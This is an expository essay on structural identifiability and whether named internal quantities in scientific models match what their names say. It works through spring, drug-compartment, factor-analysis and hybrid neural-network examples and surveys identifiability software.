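# When a Model's Internal Quantities Are What Their Physical Names Say

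## What it means for an internal quantity to deserve its name

Many scientific and engineering models contain quantities that nobody measures. A model of river flow may include a number labelled "soil moisture" even though the only instruments are a rain gauge and a flow meter. A model of a bridge has a damping coefficient, and researchers may label a unit inside a language model "sentiment". People choose these labels, either when they write the code or after training, and readers then tend to assume that the number represents what the label names. If the variable called "soil moisture" falls, they conclude that the soil is drying out.

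Whether an internal quantity deserves its physical name depends on identifiability, meaning whether the data and the model's structure together leave only one value the quantity could have. A model can predict river flow very well and still allow almost any value of soil moisture, because a change elsewhere in the equations makes up for the difference. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that a quantity is what its name says. Better evidence has to come from the model's algebra, added assumptions, or soil measurements.

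### A mass on a spring

A block of mass m slides without friction at the end of a spring of stiffness k. If q is the block's distance from its resting point, Newton's second law gives

m q'' = −k q

where q'' is the block's acceleration. Suppose an observer records q at every moment, without error and for as long as she likes, and measures nothing else.

The mass and the stiffness are *parameters*, numbers in the model's equations that a modeller fits to data. The velocity is a *latent variable*, a quantity inside the model that the observer infers and never measures directly. It is also a *state*, which is a latent variable that changes over time and carries the system's memory. Two identical blocks at the same position will go on to different places if their velocities differ, so the position at one instant does not hold everything about the past that matters for the future. (In the river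 model, stored water plays this part.)

Dividing the equation by m gives q'' = −(k/m) q, and the solution is

q(t) = A cos(ωt + φ), with ω = √(k/m)

where A and φ depend only on how the block started. Mass and stiffness enter through their ratio and nowhere else. A 2 kg block on a spring of 8 newtons per metre has k/m = 4, so ω = 2 radians per second and the block swings back and forth once every 3.14 seconds. A 1 kg block on a spring of 4 newtons per metre has the same ratio and the same period. Start the two from the same place at the same speed and they will move together for ever.

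Two models that predict exactly the same observable data are *observationally equivalent*. Infinitely many models are equivalent here, because any mass fits the recording if the stiffness in newtons per metre is four times the mass in kilograms. Together they form an *equivalence class*, the set of all models, or all values of a quantity, that the available evidence cannot distinguish. A fitting program run on the recording will still print one mass and one stiffness to several decimal places, but which pair it prints depends on the starting guess.

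A quantity has *structural identifiability* if unlimited noise-free data would fix it uniquely, given the model's equations and what the observer measures. The ratio k/m has it, but m and k separately do not, so more footage or a better camera would not determine them. A quantity has *practical identifiability* if the finite, noisy data at hand fix it to a useful precision. Even k/m could lack this if the recording were short and blurred. Among the latent variables, velocity is structurally identifiable because the observer can get it from the slope of the position record without knowing the mass. Momentum, which is mass times velocity, and the energy stored in the spring are not, because both are twice as large in the 2 kg model as in the 1 kg model.

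To separate m from k the observer needs an *anchor*: an added assumption, known value or extra measurement that removes a freedom the data leave open. Weighing the block is the obvious one. If it weighs in at 2 kg, the stiffness must be 8. A known push works too. With an applied force F the equation becomes

m q'' = −k q + F

and a steady push of 4 newtons moves the resting point by F/k, which is half a metre for the stiffer spring and a full metre for the softer one. The shift gives k, and the period then gives m. But the observer has to know the force in newtons. If she knows only its pattern over time, say that it doubled halfway through, she can double m, k and F together and the motion stays exactly as it was.

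Dividing one short equation through by m makes the cancellation easy to see. Nobody can see it that way in a model with a dozen equations, but there are formal tests for finding it.

### White, grey and black boxes

Modellers sort models by how much of their form comes from theory. The form of a *white-box model* comes entirely from theory. For example, an engineer weighs the block, takes the stiffness from the manufacturer's data sheet, and fits nothing. In a *black-box model*, the modeller assumes no physical form and infers the relation between inputs and outputs from data. A *grey-box model* takes its form partly from theory and partly from data. Newton's equation with a fitted m and k is a grey-box model, as are most models in use, to some degree.

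A black-box model of the spring can be very small. An analyst who knew no mechanics but had the block's position sampled ten times a second could find by regression that the next position equals 1.96 times the current one minus the previous one. This rule is exact up to rounding (the coefficient is 2 cos 0.2) and predicts the block's motion as well as Newton's equation does, but it contains no mass or stiffness.

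So accuracy gives no reason to prefer the grey box here. People prefer it because they can read it. When developers describe a model as "interpretable by design", the phrase usually means that some of its internal variables have physical or semantic names. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, call this the intrinsic route, in which the builder puts structural constraints or domain knowledge into the model itself, and contrast it with post-hoc analysis of an existing model. They also treat names as part of how interpretability works, using Newton's law of gravity as their example. Forces are proportional to the constant G_N, so physicists can give G_N a meaning, the "strength of gravity", and use it to estimate how a system would change with the constant without a detailed calculation.

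The same physicists distinguish interpretability from explainability. Interpretability, as they define it, concerns a model's structure, so Newton's law is equally interpretable whether G_N is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1.0 in the same units. Explainability means connecting the fitted numbers to what a science already knows, and they think a model can have it only once somebody has interpreted its structure. On these definitions, a model could be interpretable by design with every number in it wrong, though a customer who hears that phrase probably assumes the model is explainable too.

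Gravity has the same problem as the spring. Astronomers can get the product of G_N and the Sun's mass from the planets' orbits, but neither one alone. Henry Cavendish's laboratory experiment with lead balls of known mass, published in 1798, made it possible to separate the two. The name "strength of gravity" already suited G_N before then, because the constant's role in the equation was clear even though its value was not.

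### Four strengths of claim

The statement "this variable is soil moisture" can mean several things, which require different amounts of evidence and support different safe uses of the variable.

| Claim | What it means | What a user may do |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The variable rises when the real quantity rises and falls when it falls | Rank cases, date the peaks, set an alarm at a level learned from past cases |
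| Scaled | The variable equals a × quantity + b, where a and b are constant but unknown | Compare the sizes of changes, and convert to real units after two outside measurements |
| In units | The variable equals the quantity in stated units | Compare it with a legal limit or another instrument, or carry it into another equation |
| Interventional | When somebody acts on the system, the variable and the model's outputs change as the real ones would | Predict the effect of an action before taking it |

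The unknown offset b is easy to forget. From a scaled soil-moisture variable, a farmer can conclude that a field lost twice as much water in June as in May, but not that it is half as wet as it was, because with b unknown, the variable's zero may not mean zero moisture.

In the spring example, suppose a workshop records several springs in motion, each carrying a block, and fits Newton's equation to each recording with the mass set to 1 kg for convenience. The fitted "stiffness" is then really k/m. If every block has a mass of 2 kg, each fitted value is half the true stiffness. The springs' ranking and ratios are still right, and weighing one block is enough to correct all the values because the offset is zero. If the blocks differ in mass, even the tracking claim can fail. A spring of 8 newtons per metre with a 2 kg block gets the value 4, and a spring of 6 newtons per metre with a 1 kg block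 gets the value 6, so the softer spring looks stiffer. The fit is perfect in both cases, so the workshop can't justify a scaled claim from the recordings alone. It also needs to know that the blocks have the same mass.

Any positive number can be rescaled to equal any other, so recovering a single constant up to an unknown scale is trivial. The claim "we recover the stiffness up to scale" is informative only when there are several springs or when the stiffness varies over time.

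Whether a quantity is in the claimed units matters once the number is used outside the model. Holding the block 10 centimetres from rest takes 0.8 newtons in the 2 kg model and 0.4 newtons in the 1 kg model. An engineer choosing a latch needs to know which force is right and can't determine that from the recording.

Some interventions also separate the two models. Adding a kilogram to the block lengthens the period to 3.85 seconds in the 2 kg model (now 3 kg on a spring of 8) and to 4.44 seconds in the 1 kg model (now 2 kg on a spring of 4). The models matched on every frame of the film, but their periods now differ by more than half a second. Replacing the spring with one twice as stiff does not separate them, because both then give k/m = 8 and a period of 2.22 seconds. A modeller with the wrong mass would still predict that period correctly. It therefore makes little sense to call a variable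 "causally valid" without saying which interventions the modeller has in mind.

A claim in units does not imply an interventional claim either. A wall thermometer gives a room's temperature in degrees, but warming the thermometer in water does not heat the room. Similarly, a variable in a river model might match the soil's true water content day after day while the part of the model that predicts the flow makes no use of it. A user could then safely read the soil's water content from the variable, but overwriting it to simulate a wetter winter would not change the predicted flow.

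### Wishful mnemonics

The best-known warning about names in computing comes from "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", a 1976 paper by the AI researcher Drew McDermott. He objected to programs whose parts had names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A researcher who gives a program's main loop such a name, he wrote, is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself" (reprinted in Mitchell 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). He advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. In programming, a mnemonic is a name that reminds the programmer what a piece of code is for, and McDermott called the bad names "wishful mnemonics". As Paine (2009) explains in a column that borrows McDermott's title, the programmer has named the code after what he would like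 it to do.

McDermott was writing about data structures as well as procedures. Programs of the time stored knowledge as networks of labelled nodes, in which an IS-A link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND meant that happiness is a state of mind. His test, which Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* quotes, was to replace the key names with meaningless machine-generated symbols and see whether the programmer still admired the system. With STATE-OF-MIND renamed G1073, the program contains only the statement that HAPPINESS is a G1073, "which looks much more dubious". The essay adds that if every suggestive word were replaced with a random symbol, a stranger could not work out from what remained whether the network was about happiness or hamburgers.

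McDermott had a real example in the General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In a remark quoted on C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* page, he wrote that by 1976 its initials had become "a colorless term" for a program that solved puzzles, but that the full name had earlier caused "everybody a lot of needless excitement and distraction".

Mitchell argues that such names can mislead even if experts know they are shorthand, because the public and the press do not know it and because the shorthand can also shape how the experts themselves think about their systems. She finds the same habit in the naming of tests. A benchmark with "reading comprehension" in its title encourages people to conclude that a high score shows reading comprehension, when a machine may have reached the score through statistical shortcuts in the questions.

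Suppose we apply McDermott's test to the spring by renaming m and k as G0034 and G0035 and handing the equation to a physicist. She will quickly recover the names, because the number that multiplies an acceleration in an equation of forces is a mass and the number that multiplies a displacement is a stiffness. This is an advantage of physical models over the semantic networks of the 1970s, and it explains some of the trust that people place in physical models. Yet even with the equation and the film in front of her, the physicist cannot say whether G0034 is 1 or 2. Renaming tests whether a variable has the right role in the model's structure, but not whether its fitted value is the true value, and most disputes about grey-box models are about the value.

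### The naming problem in factor analysis

Psychologists faced this problem before programmers did. They developed factor analysis for test scores, as a way to account for the correlations among many measured variables with a smaller number of latent variables, called factors. If people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well at arithmetic and puzzles, one factor may account for most of the overlap. The analyst then has to name that factor, and the best-known choice is "intelligence". Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, treats the step from test scores to such notions as a case of underdetermination, where the evidence is compatible with more than one theory.

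Part of the freedom is exact, as it is with the spring. Given two factors, an analyst can rotate them, which means replacing each with a mixture of both, and the new pair reproduces the correlations equally well. So from the same test scores, one analyst may report verbal ability and numerical ability, while another reports general ability and a leaning towards words over numbers.

*On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis* (Armstrong and Soelberg, 1968) describes an experiment on how little it takes to produce a factor that can be named. Armstrong and Soelberg set up the equivalent of a survey in which 50 employees rate their supervisors on 20 traits. They analysed it by the conventions of the day, running a principal components analysis, keeping every factor with an eigenvalue (a measure of how much variance it covers) above one, and then rotating the factors. The nine resulting factors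 summarised 71 per cent of the variance and were easy to name. One brought together "warm", "active", "enthusiastic" and "ambitious", and was named Social Leadership. Another, low on "sensitive" and "democratic" and high on "responsible", was named Fascism. Armstrong and Soelberg could even recall published studies that supported the solution.

The ratings were random numbers from a printed table. Armstrong and Soelberg had assigned the trait names beforehand and ran the analysis only once, so they had not searched for a lucky result. Chance correlations in a small sample are enough to produce one. Twenty traits make 190 pairs, and if the traits are unrelated, about ten pairs will still pass the usual 5 per cent test of significance. Factor analysis groups traits that correlate by chance, and readers interpret the groups using the ordinary meanings of the trait names.

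Random data are an extreme case, but many applied studies report no checks on their factors. Armstrong and Soelberg examined 46 such studies in six journals and found that 30 gave no measure of reliability, and 21 gave no measure of reliability or validity. Preacher and MacCallum, who later defended factor analysis, put much of the blame on poor technique. They criticize a routine nicknamed "Little Jiffy", which is close to the one Armstrong and Soelberg ran, and aim to show that poor choices lead to erroneous factors and that better choices help. They are right that many bad factors come from bad practice. A better routine would have rejected the Fascism and Social Leadership factors, but it would not have settled what to call a factor it kept.

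The larger step is from a stable pattern to a cause. VanderWeele, in *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, observes that researchers often treat each factor as a single latent variable with its own causal effects, which their statistics have not established. In the terms used above, they publish an interventional claim when they have evidence for a tracking claim at best. Cliff (1983), in *Some Cautions Concerning the Application of Causal Modeling Methods*, had similarly warned that when a causal model is fitted to correlations, unobserved variables may be responsible for the pattern even if the model fits well. People who name features inside language models take the same step from pattern to label, with far more patterns to choose from.

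Armstrong and Soelberg recommended three safeguards: splitting the sample to see whether the same factors appear in both halves, writing down the expected factors before the analysis, and running the same procedure on random data of the same size for comparison. Any of these would probably have exposed the nine factors. In the spring example, however, the split-sample check could miss a factor-of-two error in the mass. Fitting each half of the film gives a k/m of 4 both times, and if the fitting program starts from the same guess on both halves, it will also return the same mass to every decimal place.

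## Checking whether the equations allow a unique answer

Dividing the spring's equation by m was enough to show that only k/m affects the motion. For larger models there are systematic tests, and a modeller can run them before collecting any data, provided that she has written down every equation and lacks only the parameter values. (A model that contains an unknown function needs more than these tests.)

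Bellman and Åström (1970) introduced the concept in *On Structural Identifiability*. They asked how much input-output measurements can reveal about a system's internal structure, and which experiments would determine the internal couplings uniquely. They focused particularly on compartmental models, which describe a body or a lake as a few well-mixed containers that exchange material. These models are still the usual test cases.

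### Global and local identifiability

Let θ stand for all the parameters, x₀ for the starting values of the states, and y(t; θ, x₀) for the output, meaning the measured quantities over time. Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, defines identifiability for any quantity h(θ), which may be one parameter or a combination such as k/m. The quantity is *globally* structurally identifiable if, for almost every θ and x₀,

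y(t; θ̃, x̃₀) = y(t; θ, x₀) at all times t implies h(θ̃) = h(θ)

for every alternative θ̃ and x̃₀. In words, no other parameter values and starting point reproduce the output unless they give h the same value. The quantity is *locally* structurally identifiable if the implication holds for all alternatives close enough to the true values, so that a finite number of other answers may exist further away. If even the local condition fails, the values of h that fit the output form a continuum, as the values of the mass did for the spring.

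The phrase "almost every" allows for exceptional cases. A block that starts at rest in its equilibrium position never moves, so a film of it contains no information about k/m, but that doesn't make the ratio unidentifiable.

A fit can make a locally identifiable parameter look more certain than it is. Suppose a parameter affects the output only through its square, and the data give the square as 9. The parameter could be 3 or −3, but a fitting program that starts near 3 will return 3 with a narrow error bar.

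### Eliminating the unmeasured state

Suppose a drug moves between the blood and a tissue. Let X1 be its concentration in the blood and X2 its concentration in the tissue, and let each hold one litre, so that concentrations and amounts are the same number. The model is

X1' = −aX1 + bX2

X2' = cX1 − dX2

Drug leaves the blood at a total rate a, of which c is the part that goes into the tissue. Drug leaves the tissue at a total rate d, of which b is the part that returns to the blood. The laboratory measures only X1. A designer would probably call X2 "tissue concentration".

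The input-output method removes the unmeasured states until only measured quantities and parameters remain. It takes four steps here:

1. Rearrange the blood equation to get bX2 = X1' + aX1.
2. Differentiate the blood equation to get X1'' = −aX1' + bX2'.
3. Replace X2' using the tissue equation, which gives X1'' = −aX1' + bcX1 − d(bX2).
4. Replace bX2 using the result of step 1, and collect terms.

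The result is the input-output equation

X1'' + (a + d)X1' + (ad − bc)X1 = 0

In *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, Loman, Browning and Baker (2026) work through this same model. They argue that with ideal data, X1 and X1' take all combinations of values, and only one pair of coefficients satisfies the equation for all of them. The data therefore determine a + d and ad − bc. Multiplying the whole equation by a constant would change every coefficient without changing the solutions, so the coefficient of the highest derivative has to be set to one before reading off the others. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) also follows this convention.

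Two numbers cannot determine four parameters. Take Model 1 with (a, b, c, d) = (3, 1, 2, 4) and Model 2 with (3, 2, 1, 4), all in units per hour. In both, a + d = 7 and ad − bc = 12 − 2 = 10. If a nurse injects 10 mg into the blood while the tissue is empty, both models predict

X1 = (20/3)e^(−2t) + (10/3)e^(−5t)

for the blood. For the tissue, step 1 gives

X2 = (20/3)(e^(−2t) − e^(−5t))/b

which is half as large in Model 2 at every moment. The tissue concentration peaks after about 18 minutes, at 2.17 mg per litre in Model 1 and 1.09 in Model 2. If the drug works only above 1.5, then the treatment succeeds according to one model and fails according to the other, and no blood sample bears on which is right. Whyte (2020), in *Model structures and structural identifiability*, warns of this outcome, in which equally good fits lead to different predictions of something unobserved.

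Reading identifiability off the coefficients can give the wrong answer. Alsammani repeats an example by Hong and colleagues in which the state never changes (x' = 0) and two instruments record y₁ = x and y₂ = θx + θ². Because θ is a coefficient in an input-output equation, it should be globally identifiable by this method. But one experiment gives only two constants, and if these are y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 6, both θ = 2 and θ = −3 fit. A second experiment with x = 2 gives y₂ = 8 and leaves only θ = 2. An older program called DAISY wrongly reports θ as globally identifiable from a single experiment. Newer software runs an extra check and prints a warning if the check fails. In one benchmark collection, it failed for one model.

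A model with several measured outputs has several input-output equations, and the modeller has some choice in which ones to derive. For linear compartmental models, *Input-output equations for linear compartmental models with multiple outputs* (2026) provides an algorithm that lets the user specify the orders of the derivatives in the equations. Earlier graph-based methods produced equations with one output and one input each, so they did not show how the outputs interact.

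A close relative of the drug model is locally but not globally identifiable. Suppose a known dose u(t) enters the blood, the laboratory samples the tissue, and drug leaves the body only from the blood. Let e be the rate of elimination from the body, f the rate of flow from blood into tissue, and r the rate of return. The tissue level y then obeys

y'' + (e + f + r)y' + er y = f u

The data determine f from the right-hand side, and then e + r and er. So e and r are the two roots of a quadratic equation, but the data don't show which is which. Alsammani simulated (e, r, f) = (1, 2, 0.5) and (2, 1, 0.5) after the same injection. A pharmacologist would describe the two drugs quite differently, but their tissue curves differed by about 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error.

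### Changing the coordinates of the hidden state

Engineers write linear models in state-space form,

x' = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

where x lists the states, u the inputs and y the outputs, and A, B and C are matrices of numbers. Let T be any invertible matrix and define a new state z = Tx. Substituting x = T⁻¹z gives

z' = (TAT⁻¹)z + (TB)u, y = (CT⁻¹)z

The output is the same function of time as before, for every input, because only the description of the state has changed. Nobody can therefore distinguish (A, B, C) from (TAT⁻¹, TB, CT⁻¹) using records of u and y. If a modeller leaves all three matrices free, the fitted state can be in any coordinates, so a physical name for one of its components would be correct only by chance.

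In the drug model, T is more restricted because the first state must remain the measured blood concentration. We can still replace X2 with pX1 + qX2, where q is not zero. Doing this to Model 1 with p = 0 and q = ½ gives Model 2. Using p = 1 and q = 1 gives Model 3, with (a, b, c, d) = (4, 1, 2, 3). Model 3 also has a + d = 7 and ad − bc = 10, and its rates look just as plausible, but its "tissue concentration" is the sum of the blood and tissue concentrations in Model 1.

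| | (a, b, c, d) | X2 at the injection | X2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (3, 1, 2, 4) | 0 | Rises to 2.17, then falls |
| Model 2 | (3, 2, 1, 4) | 0 | Rises to 1.09, then falls |
| Model 3 | (4, 1, 2, 3) | 10 | Falls from the start |

If Model 1 is correct but a designer fits Model 3, the variable doesn't even track the real concentration. For the first 18 minutes, it falls while the real concentration rises.

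Extra knowledge can rule out some choices of T. If the modeller knows that the tissue was empty at the injection, p must be 0, because otherwise X2 would not start at zero. Giving a known dose into the blood has the same effect. The data then determine a, d and the product bc, and X2 is correct up to the scale q. However often the laboratory doses and samples the blood, q remains undetermined, because a starting value of zero is still zero after rescaling. A known non-zero tissue concentration would determine q.

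Many pharmacokinetic models fix the scale by assumption. In a variant that Alsammani analyses, the laboratory measures the blood and every parameter is globally identifiable. Drug leaves the tissue in that model only by returning to the blood, so b = d in the present notation. Suppose Model 1 is correct, so that only a quarter of the drug leaving the tissue returns to the blood and the tissue breaks down the rest. A modeller who assumes b = d will fit b = 4 and c = ½, match the blood data perfectly, and report a tissue concentration one quarter of the real value. The modeller's equations would still pass the identifiability check, which assumes that they are correct.

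Travis and Haddock (1981), in *On Structural Identification*, turned the coordinate argument into a test. It relies on a theorem about systems that are completely observable and completely controllable, where controllable means that the inputs can bring the state to any value. Such a system is identifiable if and only if it is not algebraically equivalent to any other system of the permitted form, meaning that no T turns it into one. To apply the test, an analyst writes down a general T, requires the new matrices to keep the zeros and known entries of the old ones, and works out which T meet that requirement.

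### Observability is a separate question

A state is observable if someone who knows the parameters can work it out from the inputs and outputs. The tissue concentration is observable because X2 = (X1' + aX1)/b. It is still unknown in practice, since a and b are not identifiable.

The opposite case occurs in the standard epidemic model, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. Alsammani finds that when only the rate of new infections is measured, the transmission and recovery rates are both globally identifiable but the number of recovered people is not observable. That number doesn't affect the rate of new infections, so the measurements are consistent with any starting value for it. A state with a physical name therefore has to pass both checks.

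Software usually checks identifiability and observability together. An analyst can treat a constant parameter as a state whose rate of change is zero, add a' = 0, b' = 0 and so on to the model, and check whether the enlarged state is observable. Villaverde, Barreiro and Papachristodoulou (2016), in *Structural Identifiability of Dynamic Systems Biology Models*, used this idea to extend observability methods to a very general class of nonlinear models, and found unidentifiable parameters that earlier studies had not reported. Because the enlarged state includes the parameters, "observable" in a program's output usually means observable with the parameters unknown, which is a stricter condition than the control engineer's, where the parameters are known.

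### Other tests and the software

The main alternative to elimination is to expand the output as a power series in time. For the drug model with no dose during the recording, the unknowns are a, b, c, d, X1(0) and X2(0), and a program can write X1 and each of its derivatives at time zero as a formula in these six. However many derivatives it takes, the formulas depend on only four independent quantities, which are X1(0), X1'(0), a + d and ad − bc. The program finds this number by computing the rank of a matrix that records how the value of each formula responds to a small change in each unknown. With six unknowns and a rank of four, two degrees of freedom remain, which are p and q.

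This rank test, known as the observability rank condition, usually takes much less computation than elimination, but it tests only whether a solution is unique among nearby values. It misses the exchange of e and r because the two solutions are not close together.

The program StrucID does this check numerically, without algebra. It picks random parameter values, simulates the model, and computes how sensitive the output is to each parameter at many times. If the sensitivities to several parameters are linearly dependent, changes in those parameters can cancel out in the output. Heinrich, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2025), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, describe the method and note that rounding prevents any value from being exactly zero, so a threshold is needed to judge dependence.

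| Program | Question answered | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| ObservabilityTest (Maple) | Local | Rational equations only |
| STRIKE-GOLDD (Matlab) | Local, including non-rational equations and unknown inputs | Its general algorithm can be very slow |
| StrucID (Matlab) | Local, by simulation | Needs a numerical threshold; does not itself give the identifiable combinations |
| DAISY (Reduce) | Global | Rational equations only; can report "global" where only "local" holds |
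| SIAN (Maple, Julia, web) | Global, with a stated probability of being right | Rational equations only |
| StructuralIdentifiability.jl (Julia) | Local, global, and identifiable combinations | Rational equations only; run time for the global test is hard to predict |

*Benchmarking tools for a priori identifiability analysis* (Rey Barreiro and Villaverde, 2023) compared 13 tools on 25 case studies and found that most require rational equations, which use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. STRIKE-GOLDD is more general, but this makes it less efficient, as Díaz-Seoane, Rey Barreiro and Villaverde (2022) acknowledge in *STRIKE-GOLDD 4.0*. They added a faster algorithm for rational models.

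A modeller can often make an equation rational by defining new states, but a careless definition can change whether a parameter is reported as identifiable. Alsammani gives the growth model C' = rC^α, where the growth C' is measured. If the new state is x = rC^α, the software correctly reports that r is identifiable. If it is w = C^α, the software wrongly reports that r is non-identifiable, because the rewritten model omits the relation between the initial values of w and C.

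Heinrich and colleagues conclude that structural identifiability analysis is no longer a bottleneck in building models. StrucID was fast on all the models they took from the benchmark, and they found no false results, whereas STRIKE-GOLDD's general algorithm exceeded a 36-hour limit on one pharmacokinetic model. Their conclusion seems right for local analysis. Global analysis can still be slow, and a model's size is a poor guide to how long it will take. Alsammani cites global analysis timings by Dong and colleagues of about 400 seconds for a model with four states and seven parameters, 40 seconds for one with twelve states and 22 parameters, and more than five hours for one with fifteen states. Software has improved since those runs. For most models, then, there is little excuse for skipping the local test, which is the one that detects a sliding scale like q.

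### When the check fails

One response is to measure another quantity. If the tissue was empty at the time of the injection, only the scale of X2 is undetermined, and a single tissue sample determines it. A reading of 1.09 mg per litre at 18 minutes would rule out Model 1, which extra blood samples could not do however often they were taken.

The number of extra measurements a model needs is hard to guess. Alsammani reports proofs by Pant and colleagues that one count of recovered people at one time makes an epidemic model with an unknown population size globally identifiable. When they observed a cholera model with a known initial population size through the concentration of bacteria in water, it needed one value from each of two groups of people.

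Changing the experimental conditions can distinguish parameters that repeating the same experiment cannot. In the drug model with the interchangeable rates e and r, suppose the true values are e = 1 and r = 2, so the data give the pair {1, 2}. Repeating the experiment gives the same pair. Adding an inhibitor that halves the elimination rate e gives {0.5, 2}, so r must be 2, the value common to both pairs.

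Another response is to take a parameter value from elsewhere. If a laboratory study supplies d, a and the product bc become identifiable, as Loman and colleagues point out, but b and c individually do not. X2 is then correct up to scale, and expressing it in milligrams per litre requires b as well. Any error in the borrowed value causes an error in the estimated hidden state. If b is 10 per cent too high, every estimated tissue concentration is 9 per cent too low, and the fit to the blood data gets no worse because c adjusts to compensate.

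When only a few separate answers remain, rough knowledge can be enough to choose between them. In the HIV model, swapping the clearance rate of the virus with the death rate of infected cells doesn't change the predicted amount of virus in the blood. Perelson and colleagues, whom Alsammani cites, estimated average life-spans of about 0.3 days for virus particles and 2.2 days for productively infected cells, so the faster rate belongs to the virus. Rough knowledge helps much less when a continuous range of answers remains. In the drug model with a = 3, d = 4 and bc = 2, neither the blood nor the tissue can receive more drug than leaves the other. These limits put b between ⅔ and 4, which still allows a sixfold range of tissue concentrations.

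The easiest response is to rename the variable after a quantity the data do identify. If the tissue contains no drug at the time of injection, the data identify a and the product bX2 = X1' + aX1, which is the rate at which drug returns from the tissue to the blood. A designer can therefore multiply the variable by b, call it "return flow from tissue", and state it in milligrams per litre per hour, even though the data determine the tissue concentration only up to an unknown scale factor.

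Finding such combinations by hand is difficult in larger models. Demin, Pogudin and Rackauckas (2026), in *Observable functions of rational ODE models and how to find them*, give an algorithm that returns a short list of combinations of states and parameters from which all the other recoverable ones can be calculated by arithmetic. It finds combinations of the parameters alone by elimination, adds others from the derivatives of the outputs, and simplifies the list. On their largest example, a model of an epidemic with hospital care, the full algorithm took about six minutes, while a version without the elimination step had not finished after 48 hours.

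One case is the cholera model with only the bacteria in the water measured. None of its five parameters is identifiable, and neither the number of susceptible people S nor the number of infected people I can be recovered. But the product β_I S can be, where β_I is the rate of person-to-person transmission. A large susceptible population with a low transmission rate gives the same data as a small one with a high rate, so the program's "susceptible people" variable should be named after the product instead. The combined risk of infection from people and water is also recoverable. So is the effective reproduction number, roughly how many new infections each case causes, because it is a product of recoverable combinations. A health department could use this number even though the population sizes remain unknown.

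In their prostate cancer model, blood levels of the tumour marker PSA and the level of androgen inside the cells similarly determine only the product σx, where x is the tumour population and the constant σ describes how strongly tumour cells contribute to PSA. A doctor can therefore tell that the tumour has doubled, but not how large it is.

Renaming also has limits. The list for the cholera model includes the sum of the rate at which people recover and the rate at which bacteria disappear from the water, and that sum is hard to name usefully.

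### Classifying time series by identifiable combinations

If the fitted value of a non-identifiable parameter is partly arbitrary, it should also be a poor input for machine learning. *Structure is information* (Norden, Oostwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this by classifying time series. In its starting approach, an analyst fits a mechanistic model to each series, such as a patient's drug curve, and trains a classifier on the fitted parameters. When the model is not identifiable, the fitting program can stop anywhere along a curve or surface of parameter values that fit equally well. Two patients with the same drug curve may then get different parameters, and the classifier may put them in different groups.

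In their remedy, Structural Identifiability Mapping, the analyst converts each set of fitted parameters into the identifiable combinations before training the classifier on them. In their simplest example, x' = −abx, the pair (a, b) becomes the single number ab. The analyst does not have to rewrite the model in terms of the combinations, which is sometimes impossible to do sensibly. Norden and colleagues had the combinations for their four-compartment chain and for a model with a loop, but could not find a suitable rewriting of either model.

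Norden and colleagues generated artificial data from five models, with two classes each. The two-compartment case is the drug model above with a known dose into the blood, so its identifiable combinations are a, d and bc. The transfer rates b and c were about 20 per cent lower in one class than in the other. For a batch reactor, in which microbes grow on a nutrient, the classes differed mainly in how much growth each unit of nutrient produced. They compared classifiers trained on parameters fitted with every state measured, parameters fitted with one state measured, and the mapped version of those one-state parameters. The table gives the average percentage of errors on new data after training on 10 examples.

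| Model | Every state measured | One state measured | One state measured, with mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compartments | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Four compartments | 6 | 33 | 19 |
| Compartments with a loop | 7 | 37 | 19 |
| Batch reactor | 10 | 28 | 12 |

The mapping recovered most of the loss for the two-compartment model and the reactor, and a little over half of it for the other two. With a few hundred training examples the mapping helped little, because a classifier with enough data can learn without it which parameter sets belong together. After 200 examples, the error for the reactor was 5.3 per cent without the mapping and 3.9 per cent with it. The mapping also helped, on average, across a wide range of noise levels and when measurements were sparse or irregular, though for the two-compartment model with irregular measurements the error fell only from 19 to 17 per cent.

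In a small test on real data, Norden and colleagues classified 12 people who had received prednisone as slow, medium or fast absorbers, after removing every second measurement to make the task harder. The error rate fell from 0.33 to 0.17, or from four misclassified people to two, and those two were the only slow absorbers. The simulations are much better evidence for the method, but Norden and colleagues say that even there the size of the benefit is hard to predict, because it depends on the model and on how the fitting program searches.

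They also argue that the method keeps the classifier interpretable, since an analyst can translate its decision rule back into the original parameters. However, each combination translates back into a set of possible parameter values, not a single value. In the simulated drug data, the product bc is 36 per cent lower in one class, and a classifier can learn this difference. In the simulation, uptake into the tissue and return from it had each slowed by 20 per cent, but a doctor could not conclude this from the lower product.

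## What changes when a neural network fills in part of the model

The identifiability tests described so far require every equation, but a modeller can often write only some of them. She may know, for example, that a drug leaves the blood at a rate proportional to its concentration, but have no formula for how the gut absorbs it. A common remedy is a *hybrid model*, a grey-box model in which a neural network replaces the unknown equations. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that can approximate almost any continuous function if it has enough of them. The fitting program adjusts the weights and the physical parameters together.

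The physical parameters in a hybrid model keep their names, but some may no longer be identifiable, because the network can reproduce their effects on the model's output.

### A network added to a formula

The simplest hybrid adds a network g, with weights φ, to a physical formula f with parameters θ:

y = f_θ(x) + g_φ(x)

Take any other parameter values θ′ and change the network's output to

g_φ(x) + f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)

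The sum is the same as before at every x. If the network is flexible enough to produce this new output, θ and θ′ fit the data equally well.

Suppose an engineer stretches a spring by x metres and measures the force y. If she assumes y = kx, one exact reading gives the stiffness k. But her spring gets stiffer as it stretches, so she adds a neural network g and fits y = kx + g(x). If the true force is 8x + 50x³, then k = 8 with g = 50x³ fits perfectly, but so does k = 3 with g = 5x + 50x³. Even k = −2 fits, with g = 10x + 50x³, although a spring with negative stiffness would push itself further out when stretched.

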